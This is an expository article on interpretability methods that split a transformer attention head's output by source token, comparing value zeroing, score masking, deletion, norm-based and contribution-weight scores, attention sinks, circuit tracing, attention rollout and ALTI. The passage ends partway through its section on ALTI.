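# Splitting an attention head's output by source token, and what the split leaves out when tokens compete in the softmax

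## How an attention head combines tokens, and what it can mean to remove one

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It carries information from some words of a text to others. For each word, the head computes a weighted average of vectors from the words it can attend to, and the model adds the result to its representation of that word. To explain a model's output, researchers often ask how much each source word contributed to this average. They have several measures for this, and a word in a given head can be important by one measure and nearly irrelevant by another. Much of this disagreement arises because the weights sum to 1, so any weight that one word gains comes from the others.

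### From tokens to a weighted average

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers; large models use much longer ones. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every position, computes an update and adds it to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, which at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A typical layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position by itself, so information can move between positions only through the heads.

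Most current models apply layer normalization to the residual stream before the heads read it, to keep the numbers in a workable range. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that some models, including Llama 2, use a variant that skips the subtraction. In both versions the divisor depends on the whole vector, so normalizing a sum gives a different result from normalizing its parts and adding them up, unless one holds the divisor at its value from the original run. This makes it harder to follow a token's contribution through several layers, but it causes no problem inside a single head, because the normalization comes before anything the head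 computes.

Take the sentence "Anna met Clara before she left", count each word as one token, and look at one head at the position of "she". In a model that reads from left to right, this position can draw on "she" and on the four words before it, but not on "left". These five are its source tokens. The head multiplies the vector at "she" by a learned matrix to get a query, $q$. It multiplies the vector at each source token $j$ by two other learned matrices to get a key, $k_j$, and a value vector, $v_j$. The query and the keys serve only to set the weights, while the value vectors are the content that the head passes on. Each source token gets a score, the dot product of the query with that token's key, scaled by the length $d$ of the two vectors:

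$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The head output is the average of the value vectors under these weights:

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

The output projection $W_O$, another learned matrix, maps $o$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result at the position of "she". Vaswani and colleagues described this step for all heads in a layer together. In their description, the model concatenates the heads' outputs into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and adding the results, so one can study a head on its own.

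### An exact sum whose weights depend on one another

Multiplication by a matrix distributes over addition, so the head output is a sum with one vector per source token, both before and after the output projection. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) built a method on this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They transform each token's vector by applying the value matrix, adding any constant offset the model uses for value vectors, and applying the output projection. The output is exactly the sum of these transformed vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. The summand $\alpha_j v_j$ is token $j$'s per-token term, so the term from "Anna" is the vector that "Anna" adds to the total.

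The split is exact once the attention weights are known. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment that runs a model twice. The first run records every attention weight, and the second uses those recorded weights instead of computing new ones. In the simplified transformers they study, which have no feed-forward networks or layer normalization, the second run makes the model's final scores for the next token a linear function of the input tokens, so the scores split into one part per token. Methods that measure a token's contribution using the observed attention weights share this assumption that the weights are fixed.

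But a token's weight depends on every source token, because the softmax denominator contains all of their scores. The key of "Anna" therefore affects the weight of "Clara". Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this in a technical aside. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) bases an argument about what heads cannot do on the same dependence. Because the weights sum to 1, a head must place all of its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to the query. Trained models often place it on an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but has a small value vector. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, however, each head has an extra learned term in the denominator with no value vector, so the weights on actual tokens sum to less than 1.

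Dividing $\alpha_j$ by $\alpha_k$ cancels the softmax denominator and leaves $e^{s_j - s_k}$, which depends only on the scores of those two tokens. "Anna" therefore affects how much weight "Clara" and "met" receive, but not the ratio between their weights. It changes the head output both by adding its own term and by scaling down every other term by a common factor.

### Four ways to remove a token

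A natural way to measure what something contributes is to remove it and see what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 explanation methods share this approach and that each depends on three choices: how it removes a feature, which behavior of the model it observes, and how it summarizes the feature's influence. How we remove a token matters a good deal in attention, because we can remove "Anna" at four different points in the computation.

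**Zeroing the value** means setting $v_j$ to the zero vector while leaving the query, keys, scores and weights unchanged. The head still gives "Anna" its full weight, but that weight now multiplies a zero vector, so the output becomes $o - \alpha_j v_j$. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced a measure based on this edit, called value zeroing. The method zeroes the token's value vector in all heads of a layer, then compares the layer's output at the query position before and after by the angle between the two vectors. The edit can therefore affect the residual addition, normalization and feed-forward network that follow the heads, but not the attention weights. The paper keeps the weights fixed deliberately. It argues that removing a token's representation from the layer's input would change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention distribution, so the score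 would describe a different pattern of attention from the one under study.

**Zeroing the weight after the softmax.** This edit sets $\alpha_j$ to zero after the softmax and leaves the scores, the value vectors and the other weights unchanged, so the weights now sum to $1 - \alpha_j$. The head output is $o - \alpha_j v_j$, the same as with value zeroing, because setting either $\alpha_j$ or $v_j$ to zero removes the product $\alpha_j v_j$. The two edits differ only in scope. Zeroing a token's value vector in a head affects every query position that uses it, whereas zeroing a weight affects only one query position. Neither edit increases the weight on any other token.

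**Masking the score before the softmax** means setting $s_j$ to minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, token $j$ drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the weight of each remaining token $k$ rises from $\alpha_k$ to $\alpha_k / (1 - \alpha_j)$. The ratios between the remaining weights stay the same, as do the query, the keys, the value vectors and the other scores. Vaswani and colleagues used this masking in the original transformer to stop a position from reading later tokens.

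Score masking and zeroing the weight look alike in code, but only score masking rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, a step called renormalization. The appendix of *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows that a mask of minus infinity inside the softmax gives the same weights as zeroing after the softmax and then renormalizing. *Mask2Cause* (2026) uses attention masks to find causal links in time series. When comparing alternatives to its own design, it leaves out a mask with renormalization because that is the same mechanism in other notation, and tests a mask without renormalization as a different mechanism.

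The difference is large enough to matter in language models. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) examines how many tokens a model must keep for its loss to stay within a set tolerance. Renormalizing the kept tokens' weights can lower that number substantially, though the size of the reduction depends on the model and the tolerance. According to the paper, renormalizing helps when the kept and discarded tokens supply similar vectors on average, because the kept tokens can then substitute for the discarded ones.

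Score masking is also commonly used to trace where information flows. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call it attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct continuation is "Apple". They then blocked the last position from attending to the subject tokens over a window of nine neighboring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. The intervention blocks only one route, because other tokens may carry information about the subject from earlier layers, and the last position can still attend to those tokens.

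**Deleting the token from the input** means running the whole model again on "met Clara before she left". The learned parameters and the identities of the other tokens stay the same, but almost everything else changes. Every later token moves one position earlier. "Clara" and "she" no longer receive information from "Anna" in the early layers, so their queries, keys and value vectors change in all the layers that follow, as do the attention weights of every head. Measuring a token's importance by the resulting change in the model's output is called leave-one-out. *AttriBoT* (2024) applies it to whole passages of a prompt. It scores a passage as the log probability of the model's response given the full context, minus the log probability with that passage removed. This requires one run of the model for each passage and one for the full context, which takes a lot of compute when the context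 is long.

Masking a token can be nearly the same as deleting it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates leave-one-out values for single tokens by giving each token a number between 0, which keeps it, and 1, which deletes it, and applying these numbers as continuous attention masks. If a mask hides a token from every other position in every head and layer, the other tokens receive nothing from it, and the result is close to deletion. A gap can remain where the token was if the other tokens keep their old position numbers. But Ferrando and colleagues warn that actually deleting parts of an input can produce text unlike anything the model normally handles, and "met Clara before she left" is a mild example. Some of the change in the output may then come from the oddness of the text rather than the absence of "Anna".

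### What a token added, and what difference it made

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied value zeroing and score masking to the same token, the marker that opens the input of a model that controls a robot. Zeroing the token's value moved the planned actions by a median of 0.238 on their scale, while masking its score moved them by 0.036. The comparison covers one unusual token in one model, over 15 starting situations.

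The contribution of "Anna" can mean what it added to the head's output, which is its per-token term, or what difference its presence made. In a plain sum these are the same amount, because removing an item lowers the total by what the item added. They can differ in an attention head because it computes an average. For example, a pupil whose mark equals the average of the rest of the class adds a full share to the class average, but the average would be the same without that pupil. In the head, the difference "Anna" made also depends on what the other tokens would have supplied with the weight that "Anna" took.

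Suppose that nearly all of the head's weight at "she" falls on the two names, and that the head supplies only the information that each name refers to a single person with a woman's name. The term from "Anna" is then a large part of the output. Zeroing its value vector shrinks the output but keeps its direction. Masking its score instead shifts its weight to "Clara", which supplies almost the same vector, so the output barely changes even though the term from "Anna" was large.

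Now suppose that the head supplies information about which person each name refers to, and that the two value vectors are about equally long but point in unrelated directions. Masking "Anna" removes its term and strengthens the term from "Clara". The output therefore changes by more than it would from losing the "Anna" term alone, and by more than the amount added to the "Clara" term.

Counting what a token added describes the computation that took place. The per-token terms sum to the actual output, so there is no need to consider a hypothetical run of the model. But subtracting a term leaves a vector that the head would not ordinarily produce from the remaining tokens, because their weights no longer sum to 1. Finding out what the head would have done without "Anna" requires redistributing its weight among the remaining tokens. However, the difference a token makes to the output is an awkward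 measure of its share. When the two names supply the same vector, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, although together they supplied almost the entire output.

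## The case for fixed weights: splitting the output into one vector per token

Splitting the head output gives credit to both "Anna" and "Clara" even when they supply the same vector. It also needs only the model's ordinary run on the text, whereas leave-one-out needs another run for every token. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) raises a related complaint about experiments that replace part of a model's internal state with its state on an altered text. These experiments need a different altered text for each question, and some texts have no suitable one.

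Someone who takes this position can accept that the attention weights depend on one another. The softmax has already fixed the weights by the time the head adds up its value vectors, so the split describes that addition exactly. Why the weights have those values is a question that can be studied separately.

### The length of each term

To rank tokens, one has to turn each per-token term into a single number. Kobayashi and colleagues use its length, and call the method norm-based analysis. If $x_j$ is the vector that the head reads at source token $j$, the transformed vector is

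$$f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

where $W_V$ is the value matrix and $b_V$ is the constant offset, or bias. The token's score is

$$\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_j \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

Many researchers at the time ranked tokens by $\alpha_j$ alone, which treats all the transformed vectors as equally long. If their lengths differ, multiplying each weight by the length of its vector can reverse the ranking. For example, a token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 scores 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 scores 0.2.

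Because the attention weights sum to 1, the value bias adds the same vector $b_V W_O$ to the head's output however the head distributes its attention. Putting the bias inside $f$ divides this constant among the tokens in proportion to their weights. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out a second bias, which the layer adds once after combining its heads, because they reason that a fixed vector doesn't affect how tokens interact. The same reasoning could apply to $b_V W_O$. One could move it into the second bias without changing the model's output, but the tokens' scores would generally change, as they do whenever one adds the same vector to every value vector.

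Kobayashi and colleagues first tried the measure on BERT, an older language model that reads a whole passage at once and has 12 layers of 12 heads. They used 992 Wikipedia passages of two consecutive paragraphs, with an average length of 122 tokens. BERT's input has a marker at the start and a separator token after each paragraph. Kevin Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that BERT's heads give a lot of attention to the separators, and that changing those attention weights hardly affects the model's predictions. They guessed that a head attends to a separator when no other token is useful to it.

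The lengths of the transformed vectors fit this guess. Within a head, their standard deviation was on average 22% of their mean. Most of this spread came from the matrices inside $f$, which stretch some directions more than others, rather than from differences in the length of $x_j$. The separators, the opening marker, periods and commas had large attention weights but generally small scores. Separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length. The correlation was −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for periods and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

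BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors. Rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity has almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations are 0.69 and 0.28, so attention weight is also related to rarity among ordinary words, but much more weakly than vector length is.

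A short term shows that the head took little from the separator. Whether the head as a whole did little is a further step, which *One Token Is Enough* (2026) makes with the triangle inequality:

$$\lVert o \rVert \le \sum_j \alpha_j \lVert v_j \rVert$$

If most of the weight falls on tokens with short value vectors, and the other vectors are not extremely long, the right-hand side is small, so the output must be small too. This depends on the separator taking weight that would otherwise have gone to longer vectors, an effect that the separator's own score does not measure.

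In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a model to translate German into English. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the highest attention weight or the longest term, then compared these pairs with pairs that people had marked as translations. When the model has just read "a" and is about to write "student", its early layers tend to attend to the German word for "a" and its later layers to the German word for "student". They therefore tried pairing the German word with the English word just read and with the one about to be written. The table gives the alignment error rate, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better.

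| English word to match | Layers | By attention weight | By length of term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word just read | Average | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Word just read | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Word about to be written | Average | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Word about to be written | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |

Two programs built for word alignment, fast_align and GIZA++, scored 28.4 and 21.0 on the same task. When Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight heads per layer instead of four, the gap between the measures widened. For the word just read, the best layer scored 38.7 by weight and 26.3 by length. The reason resembles the one in BERT. The end-of-sentence token often received the most attention, which left the English word unaligned when measured by weight, but that token's vector was short.

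Choosing the best layer requires knowing the correct alignments. For the word just read, one could have found the best layer without them, because it also had the longest terms on average. For the word about to be written, choosing the layer with the longest terms gives an error rate of 83.0. Agreement with human alignments also shows only that the scores look sensible, since the model might translate a word correctly without relying on the German word a person would choose. Vector length is still used, sometimes for whole heads. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) scores a head by the average length of its output over a text, and measures the head's causal effect separately by setting that output to zero.

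### When terms cancel

Scoring each token by the length of its term ignores the term's direction. Suppose vectors have two entries and, in the head at "she", the term from "Anna" is $(3, 2)$, the term from "Clara" is $(-3, 2)$, the term from "met" is $(0, -1)$, and all other terms are zero. The head output is $(0, 3)$. Each name scores 3.6 and "met" scores 1. But the first entries of the two names cancel, so the larger entry of each name's term is missing from the output. The score for "met" is positive even though its term shortens the output from 4 to 3.

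Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, replace the length with the part of each term that lies along the output. Taking both $v_j$ and $o$ after the output projection, they define the contribution weight of token $j$ as

$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot (\alpha_j v_j)}{\lVert o \rVert^2} = \alpha_j \,\frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert}\,\cos(o, v_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The contribution weights sum to 1 because the terms sum to $o$. In the example, "Anna" and "Clara" each get 2/3 and "met" gets −1/3. A second version projects each term onto the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Its scores sum to 1 across all heads and tokens, and tokens cannot get high scores from a head that adds little to the layer's output.

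The length of a term is still useful because it gives the distance the output would move if we removed the term and kept the weights fixed. Subtracting the term from "Anna", for example, moves the output from $(0, 3)$ to $(-3, 1)$, a distance of 3.6. The contribution weight of 2/3, which is the term's share of the current output, reflects only the drop from 3 to 1 in the second entry. It leaves out the change from 0 to -3 in the first entry, which could matter a great deal to the next layer.

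Direction varies a lot in practice. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the cosine between a token's value vector and the output averaged 0.012, with individual cosines spread on both sides of zero. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how well parts of the formula predict the full contribution weight. For tokens after the first, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance. Multiplying it by relative length raised this to 58%, and multiplying by the cosine instead raised it to 83%.

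They then tested whether the scores identify tokens that matter to the model. For each head, they averaged a token's score over all later positions, set the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. With a good score, removing the highest-scoring tokens should raise perplexity sharply, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should barely change it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and three models of similar size, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. On a set of school mathematics problems, the absolute values of the contribution weights did best for every model and at every removal rate. Attention weights did worst, and attention multiplied by vector length came in between. Adding direction to the score brought the largest improvement. The ranking was much the same on educational web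 text. On several question-answering tests, Llama kept its usual accuracy at higher removal rates when the tokens to remove were selected by contribution weight.

This is good evidence that direction matters, but value zeroing, like the scores it tests, treats the attention weights in the edited layer as fixed. A measure could do well on this test and still predict the effects of score masking poorly. The main test also excluded attention sinks from removal, because removing them does disproportionate damage that would have hidden the differences between measures. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, taking out the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once. Contribution weights ranked the sinks lower and gave a smoother decline. But Qwen3-8B, which relies on several sinks, also deteriorated early when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed. Most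 of the measures had ranked some of its sinks as unimportant.

### The first token and the length of the output

The attention sink is usually the first token of a text. In Llama 3.1 8B, it received 71% of the attention on average, but its average contribution weight was only 0.14. Its value vector is short, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that it also points slightly away from those of later tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2. The later tokens' value vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another.

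Their account of what this does to a head starts by separating the first token from the rest:

$$o = \alpha v_1 + (1 - \alpha)\, o_{-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the first token's attention weight, and $o_{-1}$ is the average of the other value vectors after renormalization. This average, the competitor mean, is what the head would output if score masking removed the first token. Taking the squared length of both sides gives

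$$\lVert o \rVert^2 = \alpha^2 \lVert v_1 \rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the length of the competitor mean and $\gamma$ is its dot product with $v_1$. For any single query this is just algebra. The model adds the assumption that $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ stay roughly constant across queries within a head, so that the output's length depends only on $\alpha$. In Llama this held fairly well. The straight-line fits behind the two constants had median $R^2$ values above 0.8 and 0.7 in most layers, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

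One might expect the output to shrink steadily as the first token takes more of the attention. According to the formula, it is shortest at

$$\alpha = \frac{\kappa^2 - \gamma}{\kappa^2 - 2\gamma + \lVert v_1 \rVert^2}$$

which is below 1 whenever $\gamma$ is negative. Past this point the output gets longer again, because there is too little left of the other tokens for the first token to cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that sinks actively suppress information. They suggest that many small attention weights on loosely related tokens would otherwise add up to a drift in the direction those tokens share. To test this, they shrank the first token's value vector toward zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama, and perplexity rose steadily. With the vector at zero, the short head outputs they plotted all pointed in roughly the shared direction, whereas before they had pointed across it or slightly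 against it.

So the first token's value vector does matter to the model, but the formula suggests that the token's attention weight accounts for most of the suppression. Suppose the competitor mean has length 1, the first-token vector has length 0.3, and the cosine between them is −0.2. The output is shortest when $\alpha$ is about 0.88, where its length is 0.27. With all the attention on the first token, its length would be 0.30, so most of the reduction comes from the weight that the other tokens have lost, and only a small part from the opposing direction. Yet the first token's contribution weight within the head is also 0.88 at this point, so by that measure it contributes most of the output, even though the output would be nearly four times as long without it.

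### Where a head attends and what it copies

Holding the weights fixed also helps researchers reverse-engineer transformers, because it breaks a hard problem into two easier ones. The query and key matrices set where a head attends, and the value matrix and output projection set what it copies. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the head's QK circuit and the second its OV circuit. For a given attention weight, a source token has the same effect whichever position attends to it.

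In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward networks, Elhage and colleagues could multiply each circuit out into a table covering the whole vocabulary. The OV table lists, for each source token, the next tokens the head makes more or less likely. These tables explained some odd errors. Suppose a head attends to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". It must then also raise "bay" after "keep … in", because what it copies from "keep" cannot depend on which word came later. They often found such errors in the heads they studied.

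In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the feed-forward networks with a trained substitute made of features, units that often respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "digital". They also froze the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalization at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features and other known sources, including a term for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. They draw these contributions as an attribution graph, which traces a path from the words of a prompt to the model's answer.

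In one of their examples, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where heads attend, which their graphs leave out. They checked the graphs by altering features and observing the effects on later features and on the answer. But they held the attention weights fixed in those experiments too, so they could not have detected such an influence.

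For other prompts the omission is worse. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show the interesting part, which is that the heads attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. When the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also leads back to option B without showing how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later traced the attention scores back to features, but they acknowledge that this does not directly explain the attention weights, because positions compete for attention.

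Freezing the attention weights is still common. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats attention as constant when building its attribution graphs, and so does *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator. *DifFRACT* leaves the harder problem of explaining what causes the attention weights to future work.

Chen and colleagues also freeze the activations of the feed-forward networks. They pass credit backward from the model's answer to the input tokens. In a head before the final step, they divide the credit among source tokens by essentially the contribution weight, with a safeguard for cases where positive and negative terms nearly cancel. They then send equal thirds of each token's credit to the earlier components that shaped the query, the key and the value vector. This gives some credit to whatever set the attention weights, but the equal split is a convention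 and does not come from the computation.

The same frozen run also gives a score for how strongly each component influences the attention and feed-forward networks of later layers. In models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues compared these scores with the damage done by cutting each component's connection to later layers. Within a layer, the rank correlations were between 0.72 and 0.96, which is strong support for a method that needs only one run. Credit for a particular answer was a less reliable guide to causes. Chen and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". Earlier experiments had identified the heads responsible for this task. Components in the first layer received high credit on these sentences but about as much on matched sentences without the task,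 while the credit of the heads known to matter dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues could tell the two groups apart only by running the model on this second set of prompts.

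## Carrying the split through whole layers with attention rollout and ALTI

A head's per-token terms divide its output among the vectors it reads. In the first layer, each of these vectors belongs to a single token, but from the second layer on they are mixtures. When a head in layer 2 reads the vector at "Clara", part of what it reads may have come from "Anna" in layer 1. To attribute the head's output to words in the text, we have to track this mixing through every layer.

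### Multiplying the attention weights

The simplest way to do so is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They write a layer's attention weights as a matrix $A$, with a row for each query position and a column for each source token, and average it over the layer's heads. Each position also keeps its own vector through the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Rollout represents this with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and gives it the same weight as attention:

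$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives the rollout matrix:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Take the three tokens "Anna met Clara" in a two-layer model that reads from left to right, and suppose the attention weights are

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.7 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

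Averaging each with the identity gives

$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat{A}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.35 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and their product is

$$R = \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.58 & 0.42 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.39 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the last row, 0.25 of the final vector at "Clara" is credited to "Anna". Only 0.05 of this comes from attention to "Anna" in layer 2. Another 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 comes through "met", which attended to "Anna" in layer 1, and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 comes through the vector at "Clara" after layer 1.

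Rollout uses only the attention weights. If "Anna" had a value vector of zero in every head of both layers, no other position would receive anything from it, but rollout would still assign it 0.25.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a sentence's missing verb is singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They compared these changes with the attention scores at the position the model uses for its answer. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. When they instead compared the scores with gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's vector, the correlations were 0.46 for raw weights and 0.54 for rollout.

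Rollout improves much on the last layer's weights. But the first layer's raw weights had already reached 0.69 on the replacement test, so multiplying through six layers gained little over using the first alone. On a compact version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, too low for either to be much use. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest possible flow from a token. It did about as well as rollout on the replacement test and somewhat better on gradients, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

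They tested only models that read in both directions, and warned that in left-to-right models rollout would favor early tokens, which more positions can see. An attention sink makes this bias much stronger. Suppose every later position gives the first token 71% of its attention in every layer, the average Cunningham and Muça Cirone found in Llama 3.1 8B. After averaging with the identity, the first token gets 35.5% of each of these rows. The other tokens' combined share shrinks to 64.5% of its previous value with each layer, so after ten layers rollout would give them only $0.645^{10}$, or about 1%, of the credit. The first token would get the rest, despite its small contribution weight.

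*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models by following attention only from the answer's positions, and compared it with a new method based on perturbing attention. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for the new method. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) also expects rollout to give diffuse scores in deep models with long inputs. Researchers still use rollout, sometimes with more modest claims. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to transformers that predict a number from a set of features, and interprets its scores as describing how attention propagates rather than how the model's internal vectors change.

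### How much of a vector comes from its context

Rollout's equal weighting of attention and the residual connection is an assumption, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They extended norm-based analysis, which scores a token by the length of its term, from the heads to everything up to the feed-forward network. In BERT, unlike most current models, layer normalization comes after the residual connection. The vector to be normalized at position $i$ is therefore

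$$u = x_i + \sum_j \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^{h} f^{h}(x_j)$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $f^h(x_j)$ is token $j$'s transformed vector in head $h$. Subtracting the mean splits easily into parts. To split the division as well, Kobayashi and colleagues hold the divisor at its value for the full sum:

$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = \sum_k \frac{u_k - m(u_k)}{s(u)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here the $u_k$ are the parts of $u$, $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s$ is their standard deviation, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and offset. The parts again sum exactly to the output, apart from the offset.

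They then compared the length of everything that came from other positions with the length of what came from the position itself. The mixing ratio is the first length divided by the sum of the two. The table gives the average ratio, in percent, on the Wikipedia passages from their earlier study. RoBERTa has BERT's design but a different training procedure.

| What the analysis includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
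|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Lengths of attention terms | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights and identity, as in rollout | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Lengths, with the residual connection and layer normalization | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Attention moves much less information than its weights suggest, mainly because the heads' outputs are short compared with the vector that the residual connection carries. The value matrices and output projections shrink vectors somewhat, and the heads put much of their weight on tokens whose vectors are already short. The learned scale in layer normalization then reduces attention's share further. This share varies too widely for any constant to replace the one half that rollout assigns to attention. In BERT it ranges from about 1% to 61%. It is higher in early layers than in late ones, and in the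 middle and later layers it is higher than average at masked words, which the model has to fill in from context.

The difference compounds over many layers. If a position keeps half of its own vector in each layer, the route that stays at that position through BERT's 12 layers keeps $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.02%. If it keeps 81.2% in each layer, as the average mixing ratio suggests, the same route keeps about 8%.

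### ALTI and the output with one term deleted

ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention weights with shares calculated from vectors. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced it in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They start from the 2021 split and collect everything that reaches position $i$ from token $j$ into one transformed vector:

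$$T_i(x_j) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbf{L}\displaystyle\sum_h \alpha_{ij}^{h} f^{h}(x_j) & \text{if } j \neq i \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbf{L}\Big(\displaystyle\sum_h \alpha_{ii}^{h} f^{h}(x_i) + x_i\Big) & \text{if } j = i \end{cases}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{L}$ subtracts the mean and applies the learned scale, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the full sum at position $i$. The output $y_i$ is the sum of these vectors plus a constant $b_i$, the combined offsets.

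Ferrando and colleagues had two objections to ranking tokens by the length of $T_i(x_j)$. Length ignores direction, and a few entries of a transformer's vectors are often so large that they dominate once one squares them. So they measure how far each transformed vector lies from the output, using the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries:

$$d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1$$

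Vectors closer to the output get a larger share. Any vector farther from the output than the output's own L1 length gets zero, and the remaining scores are rescaled to sum to 1:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ik})}$$

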